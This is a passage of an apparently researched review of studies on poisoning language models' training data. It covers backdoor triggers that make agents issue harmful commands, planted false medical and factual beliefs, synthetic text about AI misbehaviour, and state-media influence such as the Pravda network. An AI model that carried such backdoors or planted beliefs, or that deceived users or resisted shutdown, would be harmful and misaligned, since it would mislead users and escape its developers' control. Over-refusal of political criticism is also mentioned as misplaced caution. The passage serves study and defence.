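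Post-training made this backdoor more effective. Immediately after pretraining, its average success rate in the largest model was 30.2% with the ordinary trigger, probably because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format and raised the rate to 92.0%. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then changed the rate very little. A developer who tested the model only before post-training could therefore have badly underestimated the danger.

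### When post-training removes a trigger

The studies seem to disagree about whether backdoors survive later training on clean examples. This may depend partly on whether those examples teach the opposite of the planted behavior. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the failed attack in the study by Zhang and colleagues was meant to make it do. English answers to German questions are also the opposite of switching to German. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar case, in which clean preference tuning deactivated a backdoor that the researchers had planted in a model's refusal training. But ordinary examples for a chatbot or an agent rarely include the trigger, so they do little to stop the model from responding to it with gibberish or a harmful command.

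This explanation is incomplete. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning substantially weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents, though later reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened what remained. In those experiments, a backdoor's survival depended partly on its initial strength. The type of planted content also matters. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models, unlike the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents.

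A backdoor can therefore probably survive a commercial model's post-training, but any particular one may not. Commercial post-training is also longer and more varied than the post-training in these experiments. For example, the reinforcement learning in Hu and colleagues' study used just 200 tasks.

### Does the number stay constant for complex behavior?

Planting a complex behavior in a model takes more poisoned documents than making it output gibberish. It is still unknown whether this larger number also stays constant as the training text grows.

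The best evidence that the complexity of the behavior matters comes from fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs intended to make a 4-billion-parameter model misuse its software tools when it encountered a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Souly and colleagues had needed fewer than 100 for their German backdoor in GPT-3.5. The two studies used different models and methods, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much complexity matters.

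Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison in the pretraining data of their largest model, using the rare trigger. The comparison run, with 0.1% of its data poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), had a success rate of 20.0% in 32 tries. The success rate was 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. More poison should not lower the success rate, and the team attributes the reversal to chance, since they trained only one model at each amount. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in every combination of model size and trigger they tested.

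That zero came from 250 documents containing far less poison than the 250 that were enough for gibberish. The agent study's documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained some 50,000, less than a third of the amount that had already proved too small for Souly and colleagues. The study's 2,500 documents, with about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. That is roughly the amount that reliably produced gibberish before post-training, but after post-training it produced the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, and only when the agent had 32 tries at each.

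A few further runs come closer to testing whether an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues gave models of different sizes 50,000 poisoned documents each, with more clean text for the larger ones. After post-training, the success rates with the rare trigger were 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These results support neither a constant number nor a constant share of the training data. They mainly show how much the outcome varies between training runs, and settling the question would take several runs at each size.

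Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, 100 times as much text as in the agent study. A poisoner who must maintain a 0.1% share of that text would need about 50 million documents as long as those in the study, but only 500,000 if the required number stays constant as the training data grows. At the rates that Graf and colleagues measured, getting even 500,000 comments into a training corpus would require posting more than 12 million on suitable pages. For comparison, DFRLab found about 40,000 Pravda articles in Common Crawl.

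### Does it hold for the largest models?

There is good reason to think that a few hundred documents with a simple trigger could also affect much larger models before post-training, since the attack did not weaken when the amount of training text increased more than twentyfold. But a commercial model trained on 10 trillion tokens would use nearly 40 times as much text as the 13-billion-parameter model, which is a larger increase than the one tested. Developers also tend to use much more training text relative to a model's size. The full training run that Zhang and colleagues shortened for their experiments used about 2 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model, or nearly 300 per parameter, compared with at most about 40 in Souly and colleagues' 72 models. Nobody has published a test of the attack under such conditions.

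In the agent study's main experiment, the backdoor succeeded more often in larger models, but all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. This suggests that larger models learn or keep this backdoor better when the training data is fixed, but it does not show whether they would if the amount of clean text grew with model size. The experiment also had no midtraining, which could weaken a backdoor by adding clean text near the end of training, or strengthen it if some of the poisoned pages score well enough to be used again.

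The 250-document result is a good reason to worry about simple triggers in large models, but it is not an estimate of what it would take to make a commercial agent run an attacker's program. To test this directly, Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors at several poison rates in their own large training runs and check which ones remain at the end. None of the leading companies seems to have published such a test.

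## False beliefs and dispositions planted in pretraining data

A false belief can affect a model's answers to ordinary questions, whereas a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. If a model learned from a gardening page that a slug poison is harmless to dogs, any dog owner who asked about the poison might get a dangerous answer. "Belief" here means a claim that a model asserts and uses, regardless of how the model works internally.

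Beliefs should be harder to plant than triggers, because the training data also contains true pages on the same subject, such as vets' warnings about slug poison. They should also be easier to notice, since a tester only needs to ask about the right subject and doesn't need a secret phrase. But they are harder to measure, because a clean model may already favor one car maker over another, while it would almost never respond to a made-up trigger. Researchers therefore have to work out how much of the preference comes from the poison.

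### Preferences between rival companies

Graf and colleagues planted preferences for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favored the first company for reasons such as safety or cost. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes, each on about 40 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples.

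To test a model, the team compared the probabilities it gave to two answers that were identical except for swapped company names. A model with no preference would favor the planted company about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure at the lowest and highest poison rates:

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before post-training | 0.1% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, after |
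|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

With 0.1% poison, the largest model favored the planted company 71.5% of the time before post-training, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training, the difference shrank from 19 points to 2.6. The remaining difference may be noise, because it was nearly as large with a hundredth as much poison. When the team removed the labels that marked the planted text as questions and answers, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

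Before post-training, the size of the shift seems to depend more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the training data. Poisoning rates of 0.01% for the smallest model and 0.001% for the 709-million-parameter model both amount to between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens, and they shifted the models by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively. Graf and colleagues do not make this comparison, and some other pairs of results match less closely. Still, it suggests that Souly and colleagues' finding about triggers may also hold for some preferences. Preferences between companies are probably relatively easy to shift, since web pages already disagree about whether Boeing or Airbus is better.

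### Why triggers and preferences show opposite trends

Larger models kept less of the planted preference after post-training, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked better in larger models. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. If so, the larger models must have lost more of the planted preference for some other reason.

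Part of the contrast may come from how the teams measured success. Hu and colleagues tried each prompt 32 times, which can reveal even a weak tendency, unlike the average preference that Graf and colleagues measured. But this can't explain the whole contrast, because with the ordinary trigger the largest agent often issued the command on a single try too.

The post-training data also differed. Learning to act as an agent helped Hu and colleagues' backdoor emerge, but general chat and safety examples may have weakened the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. A model that learns to give balanced answers may lose a preference between two companies even if no example mentions them, and larger models may learn to give balanced answers more thoroughly.

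Model size alone explains little of the difference between the teams' results, since their ranges overlap between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues' largest model kept less of the preference than their smallest, even though it also trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens (52 million). Zhang and colleagues, whose company pairs Graf's team reused, had found a consistent bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It is therefore too early to conclude that large commercial models are safe from planted preferences.

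### False medical claims

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested claims that could do more harm. They put AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, an open training dataset, and examined the output of models trained on it. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines. The researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, report that this increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles needed for the test cost US$5 to generate.

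The increase is modest, but the false claims had to compete with everything else in the dataset about vaccines. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a similar number of poisoned tokens was enough to create a clear gibberish backdoor. The vaccine study also has good controls. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that it compared the poisoned models with unpoisoned ones and used blinded clinical reviewers to judge the harm in the models' outputs.

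According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, the most popular open benchmarks for medical models could not identify the poisoned models. A false belief is therefore easy to notice only if somebody asks about the subject it concerns. The team also built a program that checks a model's output against a database of medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

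The researchers simulated the attack by changing the dataset directly, so the result shows the effect of misinformation once it is in the training text, but not how many of the 2,000 articles would have passed a developer's filters.

### How firmly a model holds a planted fact

A model trained on a false claim might repeat it when asked about it directly but ignore it otherwise. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far planted facts affect the rest of a model's behavior. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false fact as true. They planted 24 facts this way, mainly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been post-trained.

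One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for an oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether its work reflected the false temperature. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false, and they had a second model argue against the planted fact over four turns.

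Plausible facts generally survived these challenges, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were more fragile. A model could use the false law to solve physics problems and still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it.

Models typically learned the planted facts from 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one text, particularly when the model had to apply the fact to something else. A lack of variety may be another reason the preferences planted by Graf and colleagues faded. They had only 40 short texts for each pair of companies. At about 50 tokens per text, the largest model would have trained on each one roughly 26,000 times at the highest poison rate.

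The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference to belief. A notice at the top of every document saying that it was false reduced belief only in the most implausible claims. If pretraining works similarly, labeling archived propaganda as false would not stop a model from learning its claims.

Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed the planted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. This is consistent with the results of Graf and colleagues, whose larger models also learned the preferences well and lost them only in post-training. Slocum and colleagues planted their facts after post-training, so no later training could weaken them. Half of their fine-tuning text, up to 20 million tokens, was about a single false fact. Twenty million tokens would be 0.0002% of a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens.

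The amount of true text on a subject probably matters too. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining existing models on plausible false claims. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of answers changed from true to false, while overall performance held up. A poisoner could hardly reach such ratios on vaccines, but might on a subject that few people write about.

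Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model given a false fact in its instructions almost always named the instructions as its source when it went along with the fact. Models fine-tuned on documents about the same kind of fact stated it as their own knowledge and held to it more often when a user objected. A chatbot may therefore be easier to correct if it finds a poisoned page in a search than if it trained on that page, although the study did not test search results.

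### When a belief affects decisions

Tian and Rizoiu measured how often a false belief changes a decision. They further trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models favored the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

They then used the models in a game where a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, based on the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. A model can therefore seem to fully hold a false belief when asked directly, even though the belief changes only a minority of choices. The planted belief also caused other errors. With one model, the program's accuracy fell by 26.4 points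 because the model's inconsistent answers often led the program to a city that was neither the true capital nor the planted one.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Legal action of various kinds had been taken against 183 people, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The misleading posts came to only 100 short passages, about 4,500 tokens, but made up 1.76% of this last stage of training.

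Fifteen of the model's 36 answers about the fires included the false claim of arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the false number, 183, so a tester who searched for it would have missed the other eight. In another test, passages that used the correct figure of 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson" still taught the model the false story.

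Correcting a poisoned model's answer did not always repair its decisions. In one set of experiments, Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models on the true capitals until they favored the right answer at least 96.4% of the time. Their accuracy in the game was still only 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing, while clean models that received the same correction reached 88.4%. Correction restored most of the accuracy when the poison had been added alongside true statements instead of replacing them. These results come from three runs of a single model, so they are a reason to test more than the direct question but do not prove that corrections usually fail.

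### Text about how AI systems behave

A disposition is a tendency that affects a model's behavior in many situations. A tendency to deceive users or resist shutdown is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developer intended. The web contains a lot of writing about misaligned AI, including science fiction and safety research, and a model might learn from it how an AI is supposed to act.

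Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, including midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI filtered out. Two more models got ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then described a situation to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

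They wrote some of the questions from articles and others from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions but were not written for the textbook questions. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
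| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behavior had a large effect that extended to new situations, while those about bad behavior had a small effect that did not, possibly because the ordinary text already described so much bad behavior that more of it added little.

After post-training on clean data, the model given good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text (9% of article questions versus 34%) when both were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model given bad examples behaved slightly better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behavior early in training may make it easier to correct in post-training.

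This result depended on when the text was added. Adding about 500 million tokens of synthetic text near the end of base-model training affected the base model more than spreading ten times as much throughout. In some of the models given the text late, the increase in misaligned choices also lasted through post-training. An outsider cannot choose when a developer trains on a page, though the developer may reuse a highly rated page in midtraining.

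These results warrant some caution. The team trained only one model for most conditions because each run was expensive. The tests had models choose between two written options, and a model that picks the misaligned option may not behave that way as an agent. The filter also flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so the filtered model may differ from the ordinary one for reasons besides what it learned about AI.

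### Narrow training with broad effects

A poisoner might not need to describe a disposition to plant it. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that well-behaved models can become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers later produced the same effect in realistic post-training. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good behavior did not protect a model against it.

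Training on false facts can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger report that fine-tuning a model on documents about a single false fact weakened its ability to tell real things from invented ones, although its scores on general tests barely changed. But narrow training can cause broad damage even when the content is true. One of Tian and Rizoiu's models lost 4.39 points on a general knowledge test after training on false capitals, but a model trained on the true capitals lost nearly as much.

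All of these effects appeared when unsafe or false text made up much of the data in a late stage of training. A few planted web pages would be a far smaller share of pretraining data, and nobody seems to have shown that they could cause emergent misalignment.

### Comparing triggers, beliefs and dispositions

The amounts of text and stages of training differ so much that the effects are not directly comparable:

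| Planted content | Planted text (tokens) | Stage of training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | Pretraining | Worked before post-training at every size |
| Trigger for a harmful command (Hu and colleagues) | About 100 million | Pretraining | Survived post-training, best in the largest model |
| Preference between companies (Graf and colleagues) | 52 million in the largest model | Pretraining | Mostly gone after post-training |
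| False vaccine claims (Alber and colleagues) | 1 million | Pretraining | 4.8% more harmful content |
| False facts (Slocum and colleagues) | Typically 1 to 5 million | Fine-tuning after post-training | Plausible facts withstood challenges |
| Bad AI behavior (Tice and colleagues) | 5.5 billion | Pretraining and midtraining | Small effect, gone after post-training |

The evidence is strongest for backdoor triggers. Several teams have planted them in pretraining data, and at least one harmful backdoor survived full post-training.

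Studies have firmly established that false text in pretraining can shift a model's answers, but they disagree about how much of the shift remains after post-training. The strongest and most lasting beliefs came from concentrated training at the end, which a poisoner who controls only web pages cannot arrange. A better test would plant the same false claim in pretraining data alongside different amounts of true text contradicting it, then track its effect through post-training.

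The evidence is weakest for planting harmful dispositions, even though the examples of good behavior show that pretraining text can shape a disposition. Tice and colleagues added roughly seven million documents about bad behavior, about three times as many as the English-language Pravda site had published by late October 2026, but this raised misaligned choices by only six points. Removing ordinary writing about AI changed the models more than adding those documents. For now, people who write openly about AI probably influence these dispositions more than a poisoner could.

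## State media in the training data of many developers

Web crawlers collect state-controlled newspapers and websites along with everything else, so governments that control the press can get their text into training data without planting it. In May 2026, Waight and colleagues published six linked studies of whether this text has already changed commercial models. The studies are the best real-world evidence that shared training text can shift several companies' models in the same direction. The team concedes that each study's results, taken alone, could have other explanations, but argues that state control of the media best explains all six together.

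Five of the studies concern China, where the team could trace particular wording to the state. They had 530,694 articles that newspapers published on the central government's orders, following its scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. They call both kinds state-coordinated media.

### State wording in shared data and in commercial models

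The team compared these articles with CulturaX, an open training collection made from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match when they shared many five-word sequences. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX (1.64%) matched. Two research assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

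The share was much higher among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, where between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer and the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

Good Authority's article for general readers, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in such data as Chinese-language Wikipedia. This exaggerates the difference, because it counts state wording on any website but Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12.

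Companies could have removed this material before training, so the second study tested commercial models directly. The team chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced a near-copy of the rest. The five models, two from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, a share at least as high as for the other phrases.

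This is stronger evidence than DFRLab's recitation test because it includes a comparison with ordinary text. The state phrases were also less predictable than the ordinary ones, so the models did not complete them merely because they were easy to guess. The models therefore probably trained on the wording, though the test cannot show which websites it came from.

### The experiment that changed the training data

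In only one of the six studies did the team alter a model's training and observe the effect, so it provides the only direct evidence that state text causes more favorable answers. They used Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text, up to 64,000 documents of each:

- news articles that followed government scripts
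- unscripted articles from the state-controlled press on similar topics
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX

They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and asked each one 144 Chinese-language questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to China's government than the original model's answer.

After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three kinds of text moved the model in this direction, so part of the shift came simply from training on Chinese text, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. The original model and the one trained on web pages both answered that China was an autocracy, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democracy.

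The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. English answers also shifted. The difference between languages suggested that outsiders could look for the same influence in commercial models, whose training data they cannot change, by asking the same question in two languages.

The experiment probably overstates what the same articles would do in ordinary pretraining. The model was trained on them near the end, when new text has more influence, and it had little other Chinese text to counteract them. Every document in the scripted condition was state text, whereas about one in 60 Chinese documents in CulturaX is. So 6,400 is not an estimate of how many articles a propagandist would need to get into a commercial model's training data.

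### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from which language. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

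The team then used language models as judges to cover more questions and models. With GPT-4o, the answer in Chinese was more favorable to China in 84.0% of comparisons, against 72.6% with GPT-3.5. Anthropic's models differed more, with 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. For both companies, the percentage was higher for the larger model. Graf and colleagues' planted preferences showed the opposite trend after post-training, perhaps partly because they were planted with far less text than state media supplies.

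The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave answers more favorable to China in Chinese, so the gap is not limited to questions that researchers wrote.

Because the team controlled the language of each question, these audits show that asking in Chinese causes more favorable answers, but not that state media is the reason. Chinese text that no official influenced might also be more favorable to China than English text, or post-training might work differently in the two languages.

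An independent study found a similar gap and suggests that it has more than one cause. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave four models 36,000 writing tasks each on 60 political issues. The table shows how often the models wrote something entirely favorable:

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
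|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

Entirely favorable answers were more common in Chinese even on US issues, so part of the increase may come from a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese. But the increase was about two to five times as large on Chinese issues, where all four models also wrote fewer negative answers in Chinese. On US issues, switching to Chinese raised the share of mostly or entirely negative answers from about 19% to 30% for the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, but slightly lowered it for the two American models.

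Models can also favor governments for reasons unrelated to state media. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test in which Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten models for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for five freer countries. Some cited laws against insulting a monarch, while two models refused none of the requests. The refusals look more like misplaced caution than absorbed propaganda.

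### The comparison across countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The team asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about each country's leaders, in both the national language and English. They took each country's press freedom from an index by Reporters Without Borders.

The less free a country's press, the more asking in its own language shifted models' answers in favor of its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways that might affect what people write online. However, the pattern did not appear when the team used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so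 these languages do not simply make models more favorable to every government.

### Newer models

The paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and by the end the models it tested were nearly obsolete, so co-author Solomon Messing and the rest of the team reran the main tests on newer models and put the results on a companion website.

The phrase test now covered ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3-Max. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models completed more of the phrases, and that models completed state phrases more often than ordinary ones. A change in method may explain some of the increase over the older models. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment, allowed them longer answers, and searched the whole answer for a match instead of only the beginning, which gave longer answers more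 chances to match. The comparison between state and ordinary phrases is more reliable because each model received both under the same conditions.

The language gap also remained. All nine models in *Model Audit*, which come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, were more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave the more favorable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time. But *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares the models with one another, ranks it as the most favorable to China in both languages. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is tilted toward China in both.

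The link with press freedom also held. Good Authority shows it for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, including China. Unlike the original study, the rerun excluded questions that a model refused to answer in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, these exclusions removed 33.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions but 2.5% of GPT-5.5's, so comparisons between models are less certain than the general pattern.

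### How much state media the open collections hold

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) studied state media from many countries besides China. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages found in FineWeb and FineWeb2. About 58 million are distinct, and the rest are repeat captures of the same pages. A developer who trains on either collection without further filtering also trains on the state media articles it contains.

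"State media" is a broad term here. It includes editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets that governments control. The shares vary enormously between languages:

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Part of that from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
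| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Controlled outlets thus supplied about 10% of the Uyghur pages. The true figure may be higher, because some of the remaining state media had no label. Since 2025 the label has also covered the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, so it is not limited to the media of authoritarian governments.

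The figure for Chinese seems to conflict with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, probably because the two teams counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight's team counted state wording wherever it appeared. In the Waight team's count, 12% of the matches came from known government and news sites, or about 0.2% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The shares in the table may therefore greatly understate how much state wording the collections contain.

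In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Their share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. The latest jump in their share of state media pages, from late 2024, came mainly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. Publishers who keep their work out of training data leave controlled outlets with less competition there.

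### State media in search results

Li and colleagues also tested how reading state media while answering affects a model's answers. They asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the rival claimants. When they gave a model articles from one claimant's state media, its answers moved toward that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments write largely for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

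Articles from all the claimants together made the models' answers more consistent across languages, but these answers agreed least with Wikipedia, which the team used as its standard of accuracy. As would be expected, the models agreed with Wikipedia more often when given Wikipedia articles, so the accuracy scores are less informative than the shift toward each government's claims.

The models could read only the articles the researchers supplied, but an ordinary search would usually return other sources too. The experiment therefore shows how models react to one-sided results and does not measure how often users get them.

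### Influence without a poisoner

Waight and colleagues call what they found institutional influence. They compare it to data poisoning but say it does not require intent. When a Chinese newspaper prints a scripted report on a Party congress, it is writing for its readers, but a model may also learn from the report. In Good Authority, the team reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, though it expects them to try in the future.

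Unlike a poisoner, a government can remove text as well as add it. Someone who plants a false claim about slug poison has to compete with every vet who has written a warning. A government that censors the press can keep much of the criticism from being published, at least in its own country and language. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot, phrase key ideas consistently, and write in a language that has little training text and few speakers elsewhere. Their smaller study of vaccine schedules suggests that public health agencies can influence models in the same way.

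These findings strengthen one part of the case that different developers' models share a weakness. If state media explains the tilt, then openly published text has passed several companies' filters and still affects their models after full commercial post-training. The experiments with planted preferences used much smaller models and could not show this.

These findings are much weaker evidence of what a small covert campaign could do. The 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX are more than 12,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, and they come from years of coordinated publishing backed by censorship. A campaign such as the Pravda network can add pages but cannot silence other outlets. The tilt also provides no evidence about hidden triggers.

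A small campaign might come closer to this kind of influence in a language with little web text. FineWeb2 has only about 166,000 Uyghur pages, so about 2,700 planted pages would match the share of Chinese documents in CulturaX that contain state wording. Nobody has tested whether that would change a model's answers, and any effect would probably be mostly limited to Uyghur.

Developers can try to filter out state media, but this is harder in languages where it may remove much of the available text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They knew of no earlier model with this filtering.

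## The Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

The Pravda network republishes much of the material in state-controlled newspapers. Those newspapers are written for people, and models learn from them as a side effect, but several research groups think the network's operators mainly want to reach machines. A widely quoted audit, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Seven months later, Alyukov and colleagues put the figure at 5%. The two teams asked different questions and scored the answers differently, and neither figure measures how far propaganda has changed a model.

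### What the network publishes

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and named it Portal Kombat. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Researchers now usually call the sites the Pravda network, after the Russian word for "truth" that appears in many of their web addresses.

The Pravda sites carry no original reporting. Software copies stories from Russian state outlets such as RT and TASS and from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them, and posts them on sites named after countries, languages or public figures. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, counted 182 domains and subdomains in early 2025. Many redirect to one another, leaving 97 distinct sites, including one about NATO and one about French president Emmanuel Macron. The same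 English article can appear on the sites for North Korea and Syria.

The usual estimate of the network's output, at least 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours. They found 2,134, or about 213 per site, which scales to roughly 20,000 articles every two days across the whole network.

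The estimate is rough, because a single Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sample. It is probably also too low, as the researchers acknowledge, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. One of these, the site aimed at the United States, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. At that rate it alone would publish over 600,000 a year. DFRLab's *The Pravda network* reports that an online dashboard, built with the Finnish company CheckFirst, had counted more than 3.7 million articles by the time it was released.

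NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, presented the estimate of 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024, although the sample came from January and February 2025. It also wrote that this mass of propaganda was now part of the output of Western AI systems, but the chatbots in its own audit linked to only 92 of the network's articles.

### Why researchers think the network is aimed at machines

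Very few people visit these sites. One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT's website, according to figures from a web analytics company that NewsGuard quotes. The network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average. The American Sunlight Project adds that the sites have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. It concludes that their most likely audience is search engines' crawlers and the programs that collect training data, and it coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic. DFRLab is more confident and considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape models' responses.

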